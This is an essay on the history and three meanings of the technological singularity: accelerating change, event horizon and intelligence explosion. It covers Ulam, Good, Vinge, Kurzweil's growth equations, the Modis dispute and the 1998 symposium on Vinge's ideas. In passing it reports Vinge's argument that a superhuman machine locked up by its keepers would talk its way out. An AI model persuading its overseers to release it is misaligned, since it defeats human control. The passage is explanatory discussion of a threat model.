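# Three meanings of "singularity": accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion

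## Where the word came from and the three claims it now names

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which technology transforms the world so thoroughly that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. In most versions, technology does this by producing minds more intelligent than human ones. Proponents have mostly placed the singularity between 2005 and 2050. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers took up the idea first, followed by people on mailing lists in the 1990s, and later by philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers.

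People use "singularity" for three different claims. Accelerating change is the claim that technological change leads to more change and so keeps speeding up, perhaps along curves smooth enough to extrapolate. The event horizon is the claim that nobody can foresee, or at least foresee well, what happens once minds smarter than ours are shaping events. The intelligence explosion is the claim that intelligence able to improve intelligence would set off a feedback loop, possibly a runaway one. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the last, expecting computers to get cheaper on schedule for decades while doubting that any machine will ever redesign itself. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this split its usual form in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). But writers had been mixing these ideas for half a century by then, starting with the earliest known use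 of the word for technological change.

### Von Neumann, Ulam and Good

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote the memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it was making in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

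In that sentence, acceleration is the premise and a limit is the conclusion. Read strictly, the limit is on how long things can go on as they are. Ulam does not write that nobody could know what comes afterwards, though it is natural to read the sentence as describing a limit on foresight. On the next page, he describes how von Neumann used his huge knowledge of history to forecast political events, and calls the method "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and a singularity is a point where the extension breaks down. Someone who forecast by continuing the curve of history would lose his method at such a point, although Ulam does not draw this connection himself. Ulam's sentence does not mention machines that think, or minds of any kind above the human level.

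Ulam's sentence is a paraphrase, and it leaves open whether he or von Neumann used the word "singularity". On 30 December 1957 Ulam sent a first draft of the article to J. Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and warned him that it was "written in haste" and "still uncorrected" (Ulam, 1957). The article is therefore shaky evidence for von Neumann's exact words, but it is good evidence that a mathematician had applied the word to technological progress in print by 1958.

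The feedback loop has a separate origin, in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggests that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. A little more money would then produce one with that of the baby Newton. Its builders would educate it, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good thought this stage would bring an "explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than any science had yet seen. He guessed that it would happen in 1978.

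The most widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

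Writers date this passage to 1964, 1965 or 1966, partly because Good wrote the paper well before it was published. According to his drafting note, transcribed in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963; he finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The volume that printed it, *Advances in Computers* 6, carries a 1965 copyright.

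Good did not use the word "singularity" in the 1962 essay or in the famous passage, and he did not treat the period after the explosion as unpredictable. In 1962 he forecast giant monthly strides in medicine, overpopulation as disease disappeared, unemployment, and a single machine oracle under the control of the United Nations. He hinted at the opposite view in the abstract of the later paper but did not build an argument on it. There he noted that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

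### Vinge in 1983 and 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, started the word's current use. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published an opinion piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that when we did, history would have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

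In that passage, a new kind of mind causes human incomprehension, and the speed of progress hardly matters. Six years later, the emphasis had moved to speed. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in April 1989, a speaker explains Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. The speaker credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people. This version leaves out the superhuman mind and is close to Ulam's accelerating progress.

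Vinge's fullest statement of the idea makes it even harder to assign him a single meaning. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, opens by calling acceleration "the central feature of this century". Like the accelerating-change school, Vinge bases his date on a trend. Computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

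Vinge next described the feedback loop, arguing that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He quoted Good at length and credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway, but complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge also made the event horizon claim, reporting that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" and describing the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded".

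Vinge defined the essence of the Singularity in two ways. Commenting on von Neumann, he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". A few pages later, imagining a world where machine intelligence never arrives, he wrote of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". These definitions differ because a mind smarter than any human could in principle exist without a runaway, but he plainly expected both to arrive together.

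Placing Vinge under "event horizon" and Good under "intelligence explosion" is therefore a simplification, though it has some basis. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet records a 1995 *Wired* interview in which Vinge explained that the word fits because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The constant in his writings is the superhuman mind. In 2001 he gave it as the fundamental reason for the singularity, and the notes for a talk by Vinge (2010) begin with creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

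### Mailing lists, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

By the mid-1990s enthusiasts disagreed about what the word meant. The Extropians, a loose movement devoted to life extension, nanotechnology and human enhancement, regularly discussed the singularity on their mailing list. In November 1996 Yudkowsky proposed a standard letter to introduce outsiders to the idea, titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". His outline included a definition of the word. Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, replied that the list had already discussed several definitions. Some people took the word to mean a literally infinite rate of progress. Others saw "more of an event horizon", a point past which things become so different that people living before it cannot comprehend them.

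Finney pointed out that people from only a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do now incomprehensible, so under the second reading we are already in the middle of a singularity. In the same message he described Yudkowsky's own meaning, and Vinge's, as "runaway intelligence amplification". One mailing list therefore had three readings of the word in 1996. They nearly match the later three, but one of them is infinite progress rather than accelerating change.

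The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity there as a future period, rather than a single point, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His definition centers on speed and doesn't require superhuman machines, though they feature heavily in the book. Kurzweil also named a year, 2045, which someone who thought of the singularity mainly as a limit on seeing into the future would have less reason to try. Readers of Kurzweil and Vinge could easily miss the difference, since the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil has a page titled *What is the Singularity?* that contains the text of Vinge's 1993 essay.

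A fourth definition came from the Singularity Institute, the non-profit organisation where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg quotes it in *An overview of models of technological singularity* as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Under this definition, the singularity would have happened even if engineers created such an intelligence slowly, it never improved itself, and its makers understood it quite well.

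### Yudkowsky's three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky complained in an essay on the institute's blog that people were mashing separate theses into "Singularity paste". He split each thesis into a core claim, which a fairly cautious person might accept, and a strong claim, which goes further, usually by being more precise or absolute.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
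|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Intuition expects the future to bring about as much change as the past did, but technological change feeds on itself and gets faster | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
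| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours could make still smarter minds, which closes a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims, on his account, support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

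For Yudkowsky, a school of thought needed "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition" to deserve a place in the table. He applied this test to an old Extropian FAQ that defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked why that moment should matter, apart from the definition, and what follows from it. The Singularity Institute's own formula has the same weakness by this test, because it only names an event and the arguments have to come from elsewhere.

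He then described a "dreaded fourth meaning", apocalyptism, which is more a secondhand impression of other people's theses than a thesis itself. Someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article, absorbs none of the three ideas, and concludes that a bunch of crazy nerds expects some unspecified huge thing to happen and has made a religion of it. The joke had a real target. As early as spring 1994, the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was describing people with an "illness" who talked excitedly about the singularity and declared microelectronics a doomed industry.

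Yudkowsky's essay is less reliable on the history of the word, which it covers at the end. He writes that the term's original meaning is the event-horizon thesis of Vinge, "who coined the word", but Ulam had applied the word to technological progress in print a quarter of a century before *Omni*. Vinge openly acknowledged this. He quoted the passage in 1993, discussed it again in 2001, and cited it in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). Vinge can claim the phrase "technological singularity", as far as anyone has traced it, and the link between the word and superhuman minds. Others have misplaced the origin differently. Finney credited Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), and Sandberg credited the 1993 essay, which is a decade late by Vinge's own account.

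Whether the event horizon is the original meaning of "singularity" depends on how it is defined. Vinge thought that von Neumann's situation "would be unknowable", much as in his own version, but that the notion was "not quite the same thing" because it did not depend on creating anything smarter than us. If any limit on foresight counts as an event horizon, this meaning is the oldest, but it belongs to Ulam and von Neumann. If the limit has to come from superhuman minds, as it does in Yudkowsky's table, the thesis is Vinge's, but the word had an earlier meaning in which acceleration was the cause. Yudkowsky is right about what Vinge meant in 1983 but wrong that this was the word's original meaning.

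### The meanings after 2007

The split caught on, but the confusion continued, even in Yudkowsky's own work. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later summarized the institute's concerns in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They introduce Good's intelligence explosion and add that later authors have called it "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil's 2005 book and Vinge's 1993 essay. This attributes a single idea to the leading advocates of all three schools.

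Something similar happened on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* entry described the three schools and stated that on the site the word mostly meant the intelligence explosion. In version 1.0.0 of the entry on the newer LessWrong site, an editor deleted about 4,300 characters and left one sentence. It defined the singularity as the point at which recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that uses each improvement to make the next, becomes dramatically more intelligent than humans and the future becomes unpredictable. This definition again combined the intelligence explosion with the event horizon, and it left out accelerating change. Version 1.1.0 restored the three schools, and the entry still included them after its edit of 13 February 2021.

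General reference works still blend the claims. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, updated in February 2023, describes human technology accelerating "off the map" into unpredictable regions. Apart from the computers and brain interfaces it then lists, the entry has nearly the same pairing of acceleration and unpredictability as Ulam's 1958 sentence.

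## The accelerating-change claim

The case for accelerating change starts with engineers using their tools to build better ones, which make the next round of work quicker. Kurzweil's short statement of the idea in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) uses computers as the example. People designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, engineers were designing them at workstations that worked out many of the details automatically.

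John Smart, the other main advocate in Yudkowsky's table, started a website on the subject in 1999 and chaired the Institute for Accelerating Change, according to Edge's *John Smart* page. He argues that complex systems keep getting denser and more efficient in their use of space, time, energy and matter. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which he founded, calls this trend STEM compression. On this view, each new generation of technology can do more with less, so growth might not stall for lack of materials. Smart is more cautious than Kurzweil about forecasting. Singularity Weblog's *John Smart* page quotes a warning against "both overly free and overly determined models of the future".

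### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. An evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially, as do its "returns", such as the speed or cheapness of what it produces. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which makes the growth rate itself grow. A single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, supports exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential. Then another paradigm takes over and growth continues.

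Kurzweil thinks people miss this acceleration because they take an "intuitive linear" view of progress. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and recent experience dominates memory, so even experts project today's pace onto the next hundred years. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a century away, Kurzweil replied that this was a reasonable estimate at today's pace, but that the pace was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 years. He also wrote that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

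Both numbers slightly overstate the progress because they count each whole decade at the rate reached only at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly, a century of progress takes about thirty years, and the twenty-first century contains closer to 15,000 years' worth. Kurzweil also believed that the acceleration was itself speeding up, which would increase the estimated progress. In all of these versions, a straight-line extrapolation will be badly wrong by 2100.

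Kurzweil argues that exponential growth can outlast any one technology because a new paradigm takes over from the old one. This is his answer to the objection that exponential growth always ends when some resource runs out, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until food and space run short. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. But he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found that growth had continued through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

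Four successful handovers from one computing method to the next are good evidence about computing but much weaker evidence for a law of technology in general, because nothing guarantees that a new method will be ready when the old one reaches its limits. The *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* on LessWrong says that Kurzweil cherry-picks, and that plenty of technologies have violated the law without his mentioning them.

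### The growth model

Kurzweil put the argument into equations in 2001 and revised them for the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and let V be the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, because people who know more build better machines. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better machines help people to learn more. Together these assumptions give

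W′ = aW

where W′ is the rate at which knowledge grows and a is a constant. The solution is W = W₀e^(at), an ordinary exponential, with W₀ the knowledge at the start and t the time in years.

The extra feedback comes in through N, the resources that society devotes to computing. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially as well, and that new knowledge depends on N times V, which is total computing power rather than power per dollar. The equation becomes

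W′ = a·e^(bt)·W

where b is the growth rate of the resources. Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge, W′/W, on the left. That is also the rate at which the logarithm of W rises. Integrating from time zero to time t gives ln(W/W₀) = (a/b)(e^(bt) − 1), and therefore

W = W₀·exp((a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)).

This is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. Kurzweil's printed solution lacks the "− 1", which doesn't affect the growth rate but means his W₀ is not the value at time zero. His 2001 formula has a more serious fault, because its exponent works out to a term in t squared, so the growth rate would rise linearly rather than exponentially.

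Suppose a and b are both 0.02. Knowledge then starts growing at 2 per cent a year, and resources grow at 2 per cent a year throughout. Knowledge grows about 5.6-fold in 50 years and about 595-fold in 100, compared with only 2.7-fold and 7.4-fold under plain exponential growth at 2 per cent. Most of the difference comes late, because the growth rate of knowledge climbs to 5.4 per cent after 50 years and 14.8 per cent after 100.

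Sandberg objects that in Kurzweil's equations resources (N) grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge (W). Knowledge makes economies richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computing, so N ought to depend on W. If N is proportional to W, the equation for knowledge becomes W′ = aW². With W = 1 at the start, the solution is W = 1/(1 − at), which reaches infinity in year 50 if a = 0.02.

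| Assumption about resources | Equation | Growth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | W′ = 0.02W | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold |
| Grow 2 per cent a year on their own | W′ = 0.02e^(0.02t)W | 1.9-fold | 5.6-fold | 595-fold |
| Grow in proportion to knowledge | W′ = 0.02W² | 2-fold | infinite | no value |

After 25 years the curves are still close together and would be hard to tell apart in noisy historical data. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the early data can barely test.

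Kurzweil notes in the appendix that stronger feedback, with W growing in proportion to any power of itself above one, would produce infinities. He rejects such equations because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He then derives the double exponential from a different argument, which does not depend on outside resources. He argues that a network of n users has a value proportional to n·log(n), because each user's benefit grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. By analogy, knowledge should grow at a rate proportional to W + W·ln(W).

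With a rate of 0.02 and W starting at 1, that equation gives the same curve as above, growing 5.6-fold in 50 years and 595-fold in 100. So in that example, Kurzweil's outside resources grow as they would if society raised its computing budget with the logarithm of its knowledge. This is the kind of feedback Sandberg asks for, but it is very weak. Sandberg also notes that squaring the logarithm would make the curve reach infinity at a definite date. An argument about the Internet's value to its users is weak evidence for how strong the feedback is.

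### The dispute over Modis's turning points

Kurzweil needed a much longer record of change to extend the law beyond computers, and Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had compiled one. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis took thirteen lists of evolutionary turning points and used the gaps between turning points to measure how fast complexity grows. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes the method in more detail. The lists contained 302 events, which clustered into 28 milestones from the big bang to the Internet.

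Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap after a milestone therefore implies a larger change. The cluster around zero and decimals came about 900 years before the Renaissance, while modern physics came 50 years before the cluster that includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. By this measure, modern physics brought 18 times as much change as zero and decimals did.

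He fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic one, the standard S-curve. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, and he found it more sensible. It implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would soon decline.

Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion. He had claimed in 2001 that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* he replotted Modis's milestones as evidence of exponential acceleration. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that the data were too weak to support this claim. He had supplied the dates for one of the lists himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and both relied on the other twelve. One source was a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with dates. Kurzweil had then added the average of thirteen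 of the lists as another list and claimed fifteen independent sources.

These faults damage Modis's logistic curve just as much as Kurzweil's exponential. Modis later suggested a more basic problem, that the crowding of recent milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". People remember more of the recent past, and that alone could make history seem to accelerate. Fitting a single curve to everything since the big bang is also doubtful. A preliminary analysis in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) finds that cosmic development slowed for a few billion years.

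Modis also thought that Kurzweil had chosen the wrong kind of curve. He argued that natural growth follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and that an exponential is only its early part. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves levels off too, because the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that growth has a ceiling but doesn't expect it to be reached this century, so their disagreement is over how high the ceiling is.

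Modis's estimate of the ceiling is not very convincing. Kurzweil had written of a "knee" where an exponential starts to look explosive, and Modis showed that an observer can move the knee anywhere by changing the scale of the graph. Yet he based his own estimate on the knee, concluding from world population, American oil production and Moore's law that growth could continue by less than a factor of 100 beyond it. Logistic fits can also put the ceiling too low. In 2012 Modis wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since risen well past that.

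The two fits did give different dates for the next milestone: 2033 for the logistic and 2009 for the exponential, which also predicted milestones in 2015 and 2018. Modis wrote in a twenty-year update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. This is a fair point against that fit, but less so against Kurzweil, because the fit is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in calendar time. Each gap is about half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total and the fit predicts infinitely many milestones by around 2022.

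Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade doesn't produce such a pile-up. The last two milestones on the list are 45 years apart. His rule implies about two more milestones by 2025 if that was still the pace in 1995, or about ten if it was the pace around 1972, the middle of the interval.

Modis now counts AI as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he treats it as comparable to the Internet and expects the next milestone around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he uses a new list of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and dates AI to 2023, ten years earlier than his old logistic fit implied and fourteen years later than his exponential fit implied.

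He places AI near the peak of the curve, with smaller changes to follow. The gaps between the last six milestones on his list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the milestones do not yet show a slowdown. His forecast of one comes from the shape of the curve he chose. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's original series fits either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

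### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the law and the date of 2045. A Cato Institute review summarises the law as information technologies getting "exponentially better and cheaper". This summary is narrower than the 2001 version, which covered any evolutionary process, including all of technology.

The double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers implies that computing power per dollar would double every eleven months by 2024. Live Forever Club's notes on *The Singularity is Nearer* give the book's figure as about sixteen months, slower than the one year he reported in 2001. If sixteen months is the current doubling time and not a long-run average, the growth rate has stopped rising and growth is now exponential rather than double exponential.

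The level of computing power per dollar has also fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that his own data fell short of that figure by two orders of magnitude, and that his new book avoids quantified predictions. At a doubling time of sixteen months, a hundredfold shortfall is a delay of less than a decade, so it weakens the claim of precise forecasting more than the claim of rapid growth.

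Kurzweil's forecasts with specific dates have an even weaker basis outside computing. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he predicted that by 2029 diligent people would gain back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived.

### What the claim does not require

Kurzweil's law, like his definition of the singularity, does not depend on superhuman machines. The variables in his model are knowledge, computing power per dollar and resources. Human engineers with improving tools produced the whole trend he fitted.

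The claim does not need a sudden break either. In the worked example, the growth rate rises gradually from 2 to 14.8 per cent over a century. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that progress will only look like a break to people with our present limitations. The quantities also stay finite, although knowledge in the example grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²³ over 200 years, which is hard to believe as a forecast.

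Such a curve has no singular point, so it cannot by itself give a date for the singularity. In the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware and guessing how much computation would be enough to disrupt human society, so a different guess would have given a different year.

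## The event-horizon claim

Vinge dated the arrival of superhuman intelligence from a hardware trend, much as Kurzweil did, but he doubted that anyone could extend the curves past that date. His doubt began with a problem in writing fiction. According to *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a short online essay, Vinge once proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell, who answered, "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!"

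An author can fake some kinds of cleverness. A detective can solve in a minute a puzzle that took the author a month to construct, and a professor in a novel can recite facts the author had to look up. But an author can't show a character having a better idea than the author could ever have, because writing the idea down would mean having had it. The author can only report that the idea was brilliant and describe its results.

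Vinge (1993) similarly distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind like ours that simply ran faster would have "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to describe. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. A novelist can fake a faster mind, as with the detective, but not a strongly superhuman one. Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

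The problem carries over to forecasting because forecasts about society depend mostly on how people tend to behave. An economist assumes that buyers look for bargains, and a diplomat guesses a rival's next step by imagining being in the rival's position. These methods work because forecasters have the same sort of mind as the people whose behavior they predict. If strongly superhuman minds take over the important decisions, the methods lose that basis. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, not a place where anything becomes infinite.

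Vinge's main evidence that people were already running into this limit was the "opaque wall" his fellow writers felt. By 1993 he thought they could not realistically imagine even interplanetary empires, let alone galactic ones. In an interview with *Strange Horizons*, he said that you can often see where an author has introduced something to keep a story's background intelligible. He did this himself. As Finney pointed out, the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* were in stasis during the singularity and came out to find the human race gone. Vinge set other stories in his "Slow Zone", where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years.

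This is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks, because a novelist has to supply the character's thoughts, while a forecaster may only need to know roughly how things will turn out.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on the three schools illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. You would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

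If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it does by making the moves you predict. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict its moves. The reasoning is sound, but it only rules out complete and reliable prediction. A club player will still guess many moves correctly, such as an obvious recapture.

The same club player can also predict, before the game starts, that Deep Blue will win. This forecast doesn't depend on the moves at all. It depends on knowing what Deep Blue is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. Chess's Elo rating system even puts a number on such forecasts. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

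E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An Elo rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives about 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player is less able to predict the stronger player's moves but can be more confident about the result.

An outcome can be predictable even when its details are not, and this holds even when no intelligence is involved. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes a hypothetical terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Anyone can predict that the result will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when the bomb will go off.

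People who say that the future after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable could therefore mean claims of quite different strength:

| Grade | Claim about a world shaped by superhuman minds | The same claim about a game against Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Less predictable | Forecasts will be less reliable than they are now | You will guess fewer of its moves than you would of an ordinary player's |
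| Unpredictable in detail | Nobody can foresee the particular plans and inventions, though some broad features can be forecast | You cannot say how it will win, but you can say that it will |
| Unknowable | No forecast is any better than a blind guess | You cannot even say who will win |

The chess argument supports the claim that the future is unpredictable in detail. The strong claim, as Yudkowsky summarizes it, is that the future is absolutely unpredictable. That doesn't follow from the chess example, because chess games aren't absolutely unpredictable.

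Chess is an easy case, though, because everyone knows what counts as winning. Even if you know that a superhuman mind will get what it wants, you can predict very little without knowing what that is. The rules of chess are also fixed and public. Outside chess, a smarter mind might do things that nobody else knew were possible.

### The 1998 symposium

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea properly. He tried to fix this with *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), for which he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did. Good, whose intelligence explosion Vinge had built on, was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each commentator, and then anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list from 6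 to 20 September.

In his own comment, Hanson disputed Vinge's "opaque wall". Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this assumes a single ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand anything much higher up. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they already know a good deal about minds in general from computer science, psychology and the study of animals. Groups also understand things that no single member does, so humanity can understand more than one brain can. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as it always does, rather than stop at a wall.

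Hanson had made a related point that July in a post titled *Incomprehensible Minds*. He proposed imagining many possible minds, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, and asking which ones someone could build and would want to build. The idea of an incomprehensible god implies that this work is futile because it would miss the most important concepts.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, supported Hanson with a more mathematical argument. People can act as universal Turing machines, so with enough time and memory they could carry out any computation that a computer can. On this view, a posthuman differs from us as a fast computer with a large memory differs from a slow one with a small memory, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan accepted that some ideas could be too big for our minds to hold, which is a serious concession about prediction. A person with a pencil could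 in principle work through Deep Blue's program by hand, but not in time to help during the game. Sullivan's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that anything would be permanently beyond human understanding, but little reason to think that people could foresee it in time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom split Vinge's idea into three claims and doubted the one about unpredictability. He noted that claiming nobody could know what will follow the singularity is much stronger than admitting that we don't know. Anyone convinced of the stronger claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not predict how their actions would affect the world afterwards.

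This shows that the belief would be paralysing, not that it is false. But Vinge did not act as though he held it. In 1993 he wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions and can make things happen in less harmful ways, although it may be unclear which nudge is right. He also argued that locking up a superhuman machine would not work, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out. He could not have made that argument if he thought the behaviour of such minds was strictly unknowable.

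Bostrom then listed things he thought people could predict:

- A superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If several independent superintelligences were competing, economics would explain some of what they did.
- The people who built the first superintelligence could shape its values, and with its advanced technology it would make the world fit those values. Someone who worked out what its builders would value could therefore predict a lot about where the world would end up.

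Some of these forecasts are more secure than others. The first depends on the superintelligence wanting more space or materials. Vinge suggested in his replies that such beings might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. The forecast based on values depends on the builders giving the superintelligence the values they intended. Bostrom allowed that they might fail by accident, but treated this as a serious mistake rather than the normal case. If such mistakes are common, knowing what the builders wanted would help much less.

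He also distinguished predicting a world from understanding it. We might know that a superintelligence will fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, and still not know what the experiences would feel like or what physical structures would produce them. To that extent, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even if we could predict much of what they did.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, took "predictable" to mean that we don't give every possible future the same probability. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, a forecaster can make progress by ruling things out. Physics gives strong reasons to think that nothing can send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies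 unknown quantum states. Those limits would bind a superhuman mind too. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast politics or economics once such a mind existed, since both are already hard to forecast.

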